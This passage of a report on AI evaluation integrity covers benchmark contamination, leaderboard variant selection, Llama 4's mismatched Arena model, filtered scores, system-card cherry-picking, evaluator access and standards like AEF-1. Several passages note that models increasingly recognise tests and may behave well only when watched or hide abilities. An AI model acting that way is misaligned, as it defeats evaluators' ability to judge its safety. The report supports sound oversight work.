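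In its first reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch accepted that it should have insisted on being open with contributors, and disclosed that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Even a company that keeps such a promise can use the problems to decide what its models should practise or which version to release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on held-out problems.

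Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and access from the outset. It also prepared a held-out set of 50 problems. In its first reply it described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but it later clarified that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. Withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection than withholding the whole set, because a company can pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

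Epoch has since used problems with held-out solutions to check OpenAI's models. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. This 10-point gap is larger than Corvane's but is weaker evidence, because with only 53 problems in the held-out group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points.

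OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group in FrontierMath, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, a difference that Epoch did not find statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the 20, and Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting. That finding is correct but only mildly reassuring. Both models did much better on the 20 problems kept back, so those problems may be easier, which could hide any benefit from access to the other 28.

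Secrecy also meant that few people could notice mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original benchmark. If Epoch had published a hash of each problem at the start, outsiders could later have confirmed that the other 203 were unchanged.

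Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, even though OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were still unsolved in August 2026, so the benchmark has no answer key to leak. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it, so Epoch will eventually need new problems. Safety evaluators can rarely copy this design, because no program can conclusively check whether a piece of advice is harmful.

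### Test owners that sell to the companies they rank

A test owner can favour a customer without showing it any questions. Scale AI ranks models on private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, including OpenAI. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that such a company has an incentive to choose questions that suit its customers. They also describe how bias can arise without bad faith. If the same experts write a model's training answers and later judge its test answers, they may prefer that model because it writes the way they do.

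Bansal and Maini simulated this with AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost the same rating on a popular leaderboard, each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better response to each query. The copy trained on Claude's answers won 61% of the comparisons when Claude judged but only 49% when GPT-4o did. Changing the judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

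The experiment shows that this bias can arise without leaked questions, but it does not establish how strong the bias is among human experts. AI judges are known to favour their own writing, and Bansal and Maini write that they do not see the effect in the current SEAL rankings. They recommend that test owners disclose their financial ties to developers and separate the people who produce training data from those who evaluate models.

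Truong and colleagues propose a broader compromise: hide the questions but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this. Their example is the SAT, an American university admissions test. Its owner keeps questions still in use confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders could use the same kind of information to challenge an AI benchmark without seeing its questions.

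Deciding how much of the scoring to reveal is harder. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which keeping the weight of each measure secret reduces gaming. If a company knows two possible sets of weights but not which one will apply, it has to spread its effort across all the measures. But the weights in a hidden test can reward the wrong skill, as a recent simulation illustrates.

### A simulation of private tests

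In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has an ability level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and independent action. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum of these abilities, with weights based on each group's needs. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

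The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Accidents happen and the media covers them. Customers then switch developers, the regulator steps in and funders move their money. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while in a larger set those decisions followed simple rules.

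Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. In the runs with Claude, private tests narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the rule-based runs, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

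The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but the developers' models in the simulation are better at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more. The private version of the clinical benchmark gives more weight to reasoning and less to knowledge, which raises these models' scores. Suppose a model has 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. If knowledge counts for 70% of the score and reasoning for 30%, the model scores 0.56, but with equal weights it scores 0.60. Doctors who use the model are no better off, so the score, which already overstated the model's value to them, now overstates it more.

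The consistent effects came from changing the benchmarks' weights rather than from secrecy itself. When the researchers kept each benchmark's weights unchanged and made only the reporting private, each gap widened in 40–70% of the runs with Claude, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers set the changed weights by hand, and those weights represent several things at once, including memorisation, practice on the type of task and hidden questions that test different skills. The simulation therefore cannot show how well a held-out set prevents memorisation, which is the main reason to have one.

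Which benchmarks are affected also depends on which others are in use. When Dave and colleagues added a test of expert knowledge at the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. They offer their results as hypotheses, not predictions, because they chose the weights and defined satisfaction themselves and had no real market to compare with. They did not check whether any real private benchmark shifts credit in this way. The owner of a medical benchmark could check by running the same models on the benchmark's public and hidden questions and comparing both sets of scores with separate tests of medical knowledge and general reasoning. If the hidden scores followed the reasoning scores more closely than the public ones did, the hidden test would have the same flaw as the simulated one.

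## Stopping developers from choosing which models and scores are shown

A developer that never sees a test's questions can still mislead the public by choosing which results to publish. Suppose Corvane enters 27 versions of its chatbot on a public leaderboard under made-up names and releases only the highest-scoring one. The published score is genuine, but it is probably too high, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know about the other 26 versions.

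### How much luck the best of 27 contains

Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, and that the error in each score is independent and normally distributed. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x standard errors, and φ(x) the density of the same distribution. The probability that all 27 errors are below x is Φ(x)²⁷, so the expected value of the largest error, integrating over all x, is:

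∫ x · 27φ(x)Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

Corvane should therefore expect the highest of its 27 scores to be about two standard errors above that version's true level. A single version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring that far above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 46%.

A score's standard error depends on the leaderboard. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a model with score A beats one with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. If a model meets equally strong opponents in n votes with no ties, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points.

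| Equal versions tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each | In points, after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Collecting more votes for each version reduces the gain, but only by the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

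### Meta's 27 variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any.

The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so they also collected several thousand comparisons from the live site over three months. They identified the maker of each anonymous model by asking the model, an approximate method. Those three months included the run-up to Llama 4, so the count may exaggerate Meta's use of private testing relative to its rivals. The researchers also lacked the private variants' scores, so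 they could not measure how much selection helped Llama 4.

The researchers also estimated the effect with a simulation and an experiment on the real leaderboard. In the simulation, the variants' true scores averaged 1,200, and the best of 20 came out about 50 points above that average. For the experiment, Cohere, an AI developer where several of the researchers work, entered the same small model twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

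Arena disputed the size of the effect. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The table gives a similar figure, 14 points, but it ignores ties and so slightly overstates the noise. Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticised an earlier version of the simulation, which had put the gain at 100 points. Arena objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. It also argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

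Arena is right that luck accounts for much less than 50 points, and the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. But a developer that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this luck, and here 17 points were enough to pass four competitors. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could test several variants and the other developer entered only one.

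Finding a variant that really is better does no harm if the developer releases that variant and Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found this disappointing because the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores, and the public never sees the scores of the models it discards.

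### What else private testing gives a developer

Private variants also collect prompts from Arena's users. Cohere raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants instead of one. These prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, the next month.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model of similar size on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The copy whose mixture was 70% Arena data beat it on 49.9%, but did slightly worse than the first copy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment shows that the data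 helps with Arena-style prompts, but not how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, that large companies build more models, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. However, it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear to some of them.

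### Arena's later rules

On 18 September 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark stays until the model has collected "enough" new votes. This rule covers more models than Arena's original plan, which applied only where more than ten models had been tested in parallel. But the rule doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, whereas the plan required 2,000.

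New votes remove the luck from a variant's score only if they replace the old ones. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 that made the variant look best, about half of the boost from luck remains.

Arena's April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every developer test multiple variants. Arena shares the results privately with the developer, requires as few as 1,000 votes per variant, and allows the developer to withdraw an unreleased model during the test. It sets no fixed limit on variants and doesn't require anyone to publish how many a developer tried. Arena did adopt another recommendation, a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

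### A simulation of paid submissions

A leaderboard operator that charged for each submission would have a financial reason to allow many of them. Dave and colleagues explored this in the simulated AI market they had used to study private tests, making the evaluator a company that charged developers per submission. In the runs where Claude made decisions, each developer could submit up to ten times a month and keep its best score.

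In both simulation runs with Claude, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction widened, by 0.011 and 0.008, on scores that are typically around 0.7. One developer gained 8 percentage points of market share on average while spending slightly less of its budget on safety. The market became less concentrated in these two runs but more concentrated in 30 runs with rule-based decisions, and neither result is firmly established.

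Two runs are too few to estimate the size of an effect. The researchers also changed several other things. Developers who paid got advance information about how new benchmarks would weight different abilities, and some received extra money from a parent company. Even a reliable result would therefore not show that repeated submissions caused the effect. The researchers' formula for the benefit of repeated submissions, √(2 ln N) standard errors, also overstates the benefit when there are few submissions. For ten submissions it gives 2.1, but the exact figure is 1.5.

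### When the released model is not the one tested

Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, better than GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released. The Arena version had "Experimental" in its name, but Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Score differences between models are often marginal, according to the same article, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality.

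Even if the score of 1,417 was perfectly accurate, users could not have relied on it to judge the model they could download, so luck was not the main problem here.

The same thing can happen across a whole table of results. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks and that results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Readers assume that one model earned all the scores in a column, so a column that combines scores from several models misleads them about what any one model can do.

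Volkswagen is the best-known precedent from another industry, although its method was different. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road. Repeating the regulator's laboratory test would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed each time.

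AI models increasingly recognise tests too, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, even if the developer is honest and releases exactly the model that evaluators tested.

### Safeguards and updates that change the product

Safety measures can also make the delivered model differ from the tested one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble several independent organisations had testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Software screened each prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and either blocked flagged prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model could therefore answer under the newer model's name, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out when it had.

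Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93% when an older model answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals counted them as failures. Its score on Vals's overall index was nearly the same either way.

Both figures are useful, but for different claims. Finding out whether the underlying model could help make a weapon requires a test without the filters, because a thief or an insider might get around them. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs a test with the filters on, because it needs to know what its staff would receive. The figure with filters goes out of date more easily, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

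Ordinary updates cause the same problem. If outside evaluators test Corvane's chatbot on 1 May and Corvane retrains it on 20 May, then by June the report describes a version that is no longer available. The report is not evidence that the update made the chatbot safer, although it may well have.

### What system cards leave out

A developer has even more freedom in its own system card, because it chooses the tests as well as the models. Suppose Corvane runs 40 safety tests on a new chatbot that is exactly as safe as the old one. About 20 scores will rise by chance. Corvane can report 12 of those and leave out every decline, and every number will be true. Readers could see the problem if they knew Corvane had run 40 tests.

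Readers can rarely check a published result against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

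Those disagreements do not necessarily come from dishonesty, because a model's score can change with the wording of the prompt or with the settings that control how much its answers vary. 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside organisations had both reported a result, the outside organisations supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

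A score can also be missing because the evaluator chose not to test the model. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

### Registering tests in advance

Corvane could give an outside body a list of its planned tests before it runs any of them. The list would identify the exact model, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the publication date. Anyone could later compare the list with the system card and ask what happened to any missing tests.

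Arena already applies part of this idea to publicly available models. Once a test of one of these models begins, nobody can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Arena exempts unreleased models, but developers do most of their selecting among those.

Registration fails if Corvane runs all 40 tests in private and then registers only the 12 that went well. It works better if an outsider chooses some of the tests, or if Corvane has to register every safety test it runs after a fixed point, such as the end of training. Even then, the outside body would need access to Corvane's records to find unregistered tests.

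### Limiting submissions and publishing every result

Singh and colleagues recommend a strict limit on private variants and suggest three at a time for each developer. If the variants are equally good, this cuts the amount by which chance is expected to inflate the top score from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. A developer could still test three variants this week and three more next week, so the total for each launch also needs a limit, which they propose.

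Neither limit affects what developers do on their own computers. ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, so Corvane could compare 27 variants on ArenaHard and enter only the winner. Choosing this way would not inflate the winner's Arena score through lucky votes, because Corvane would have chosen before anyone voted. But Corvane would still be choosing the variant that best suits Arena voters' tastes, which may not be the safest or most useful one.

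Singh and colleagues also want every score to stay public permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then compare the top-scoring variant with the rest. But competitors would learn about unfinished products, and developers might respond by testing less in public. Arena would also have to drop its rule of listing only models that people can use.

A less burdensome option would be to publish only the number of variants, their average score and the standard error of each score. Suppose Arena disclosed that Corvane had tested 27 variants with an average of 1,290 and a standard error of 6, and that the best had scored 1,303. A reader could work out that the best of 27 identical models would get about the same score by chance. The disclosure would reveal nothing about Corvane's products, but it would miss any tests that Corvane ran elsewhere.

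### Identifying the exact version

A result should include the model's dated version, the developer's standing instructions to the model, its settings and any active filters, because a name like "Corvane Chat" is too imprecise for a model that changes every month. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older image model from xAI, because the plain name now referred to the latest version. It also restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July 2026 onwards. When developers show a model on Arena shortly before release, Arena requires written confirmation that the released model will be identical, and it removes the score if the two differ.

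A label doesn't prove which model is running on a company's servers. Outsiders can check by sending the same prompts to the tested model and the live service many times and comparing the answers statistically. Suppose the tested version of Corvane's chatbot answers "yes" to a question in 120 of 200 attempts, and the live service does so in 90 of 200. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.9. If the two models were the same, a gap this large would occur about once in 400 comparisons. An evaluator who used 50 such questions would need a stricter threshold, or a single test combining them all, to avoid false alarms.

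In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied a more general version of this method to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. A service may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference doesn't establish bad faith. The method can miss changes that affect only rare prompts, and using it on a closed model requires trustworthy samples from the time of the original test.

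### Retesting after release

Retesting the chosen model through an ordinary customer account checks the version people receive and produces a new score unaffected by luck in earlier tests. Arena comes close to this by collecting new votes after release, and it removes models that do not stay available for at least 30 days.

Evaluators should repeat the test after each major update, but a change made the day after a retest can go unnoticed until the next one. Retesting also repeats any fault in the original test. If Corvane has trained its chatbot to please Arena's voters, the chatbot will score highly again in new votes. A retest also can't detect a chatbot that recognises tests and behaves better in them.

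### Structured reports

A standard form makes omissions easier to see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report cover six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and what changes would make the result out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
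- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Authors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The rule on outdated results would be particularly useful for Corvane's May report, because the evaluators could state in advance that the report would no longer be valid if the model were substantially retrained.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each subject. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Many were developers' reports on their own models and may have had no outside evaluator to describe. But the seven reports by outside evaluators all scored zero on selection and payment, so readers could not judge from them how independent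 the evaluators were.

These grades measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report that discloses that nobody reviewed it, and explains why, can earn full marks for that subject. A developer could complete a perfect card for each of the 12 tests it liked and write nothing about the other 28. Reuel and colleagues' system has the same gap, because it builds its records from published material and leaves registering planned tests to separate systems. Structured reports therefore need an accompanying register of planned tests, so that readers can see which tests have no report.

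## Securing the evaluator's access, time and right to publish

A structured report discloses the conditions of a test, but the evaluator must first negotiate those conditions with a developer that has much more power. The developer owns the model, sets the release date and can invite another evaluator instead. Suppose Corvane lets its university group test an early version of the chatbot through a chat window, for five days, with every filter on, and asks it to cover only biology. The group reports that it found nothing alarming. Corvane then announces that independent experts examined the chatbot before release and found no serious danger. The group's report is accurate, but most people will take the announcement to mean far more than five days of biology questions could show. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built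 system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Terms to settle before the test

Corvane could use any of these eight terms to narrow the group's findings without falsifying anything:

| Term | How Corvane could narrow the finding | What the group should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Offer the April version when customers will get the May one | The release candidate, and a retest if it changes |
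| Depth of access | Offer a chat window without the tools customers will have | The same tools, the model's written reasoning and permission to retrain a copy |
| Safeguards | Leave the filters on, so that a blocked answer looks like ignorance | Tests with and without filters and refusal training |
| Internal documents | Hand over a summary of its own tests | Full results, including those of abandoned tests |
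| Working days | Start the clock before the accounts work | A minimum number of days, counted from the first successful login |
| Scope | Exclude hacking, or the stronger model its engineers use | A published list of exclusions, with the name of whoever chose them |
| Redaction | Remove the worrying figure and leave the reassuring sentence | Fixed grounds for redaction, and the right to state whether it affects the conclusion |
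| Publication | Require consent, or a delay until after the launch | The right to publish by a set date without consent |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' biology capabilities, tests models both with and without safeguards. It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, according to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both kinds of test for a later model. Without the filters, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

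Tools matter for a similar reason. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, but current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. An evaluator with only a chat window will therefore miss much of what these models can do.

Internal documents let an evaluator check the developer's argument as well as its model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, problems METR could not have found by prompting the model.

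Access to documents can also be incomplete. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other work with the company. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, so its review does not amount to approval of the omissions.

### The AEF-1 standard

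An evaluator that negotiates alone has little to appeal to when a developer offers poor terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote a common standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Each condition is a statement that should be true of an evaluation once it is over. Section 2.2, for example, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest, and a matching question on the checklist that evaluators complete covers whether any of their staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

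SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, describes its main requirements under five headings:

- Access and resources: the evaluator discloses which versions it could test, and states publicly if its access was insufficient.
- Conflicts of interest: no funding depends on the results.
- Autonomy: the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
- Transparency: the report contains enough detail about tests, settings and access for readers to interpret the results.
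- Sensitive information: the developer can point out confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

An evaluator can follow most of these rules even when the developer treats it badly, as long as it tells readers how it was treated. That makes the standard easy to adopt, but it also means that a completed checklist doesn't show that the evaluation was good, so readers need to look at the answers.

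In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The employment question misses an evaluator who left the developer last month or is considering a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Section 2.2 also covers only control by the company being tested, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held.

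The Forum could fix those gaps by adding a few questions, but Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if it has never taken money from the developer. Disclosure helps little because almost every evaluator would have to disclose the same interest.

### Four days with Astra

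OpenAI's Astra model shows what the standard can and can't do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received only four business days (six calendar days). It also noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that minimum, and less time than it had with GPT-5.5, which it could access for six weekdays between 2 and 9 April.

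A simple calculation shows how much a short test can weaken a reassuring result. Suppose Corvane's evaluators try to get dangerous instructions from the chatbot 50 times a day and never succeed. If p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and the n attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit on p solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If evaluators make 1,000 attempts over 20 days and no attack succeeds, they can rule out a success rate above about 0.3%. If they make only 200 attempts over four days, they can rule out only a rate above 1.5%. If they spend the first two days setting up their software, the limits rise to 0.33% and 3%, so the shorter test's limit is nine times as high. In each case, the evaluators could truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

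Ending a test early weakens a worrying result much less than a reassuring one. If the evaluators obtain dangerous instructions on the first morning, the finding stands however soon Corvane ends the test. Short tests therefore tend to favour the developer, even if it chose the date for purely commercial reasons.

Astra was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

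SecureBio could have refused the four days, but OpenAI might then have released Astra without SecureBio's tests. Accepting a poor offer and describing it honestly was probably the better choice for that one model. But if every evaluator always accepts, developers have no reason to offer more. Members of the Forum could agree to call any evaluation shorter than a set number of days a "limited test", both in the report's title and in any statement they allow the developer to quote. No evaluator would then be alone in insisting on the label, and Corvane would find it harder to present five days as a full examination.

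Developers have a real objection to 20 days, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits and a competitor may release first. Corvane could start the evaluators on a nearly finished version and reserve the last five days for the release candidate. By then the evaluators would have their software working and could repeat the tests whose results were most likely to change. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 covered two pre-release versions.

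### What each assurance level can support

More access lets an evaluator make stronger claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly that a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
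| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | That the company as a whole follows its stated policies | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider access across systems, processes and staff, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The same, with greater confidence and over the full range of risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Full access to internal information over several years | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

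Most public confusion is about the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the university group could report that the version of the chatbot it received refused most dangerous requests, but it would have to trust Corvane that this was the version on sale and that Corvane's own tests agreed. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an AAL-2 audit would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between a company's policies and its conduct. The auditor would need governance records and staff interviews as well as the model.

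The levels do not measure an auditor's competence, so a weak auditor with complete access could still miss a problem that a good one might find from outside. Several contributors to the proposal also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment, so they are not neutral about whether developers need more of it. The scale is still useful because auditors who use it must state what they took on trust.

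### The case for more than query access

Most evaluators have query access: they send prompts and read the answers. This is cheap and fairly safe for the developer, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In a statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning, or examine the activity inside it, has some chance of noticing that the model has recognised the test. Retraining a copy of the model on a few examples can also reveal an ability that it would otherwise hide or refuse to use.

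Some findings depend on models that outsiders cannot query, such as METR's estimate that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Data on unreleased models made that argument untenable.

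Developers have good reasons to be careful with this kind of access. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and every additional person with access is another target for thieves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that a detailed description of safeguards could help someone defeat them, and that perfectly replicating a developer's tests may be impossible if it would expose trade secrets or require infrastructure the company cannot securely share.

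These are reasons to control access, not to refuse it entirely. Brundage and colleagues point to methods from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some files are too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse them and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would need a way to check the system, because Corvane could otherwise influence the summary through the system's instructions.

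Evaluators also have information to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. The ARC Prize Foundation faces this problem with its secret games.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the prompts or receiving Google's secrets. The two sides agreed on redactions to the code and used hardware attestation, in which a computer chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. An evaluator can check that record before sending any questions. The pilot reduced AVERI's need to trust Google, but AVERI still had to trust it for part of the process. The method also protects only the test material,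 and AVERI would have needed other access to examine Google's decisions.

### Protecting researchers nobody invited

University researchers, journalists and hobbyists can test any public chatbot through an ordinary account, without an invitation that the company could withdraw. They can do so whenever they choose and publish what they find. But they are legally vulnerable. To find out whether Corvane's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to break them, which Corvane's terms of service may forbid. Corvane could then close the account or threaten to sue, and a researcher without a legal department may give up after one threatening letter.

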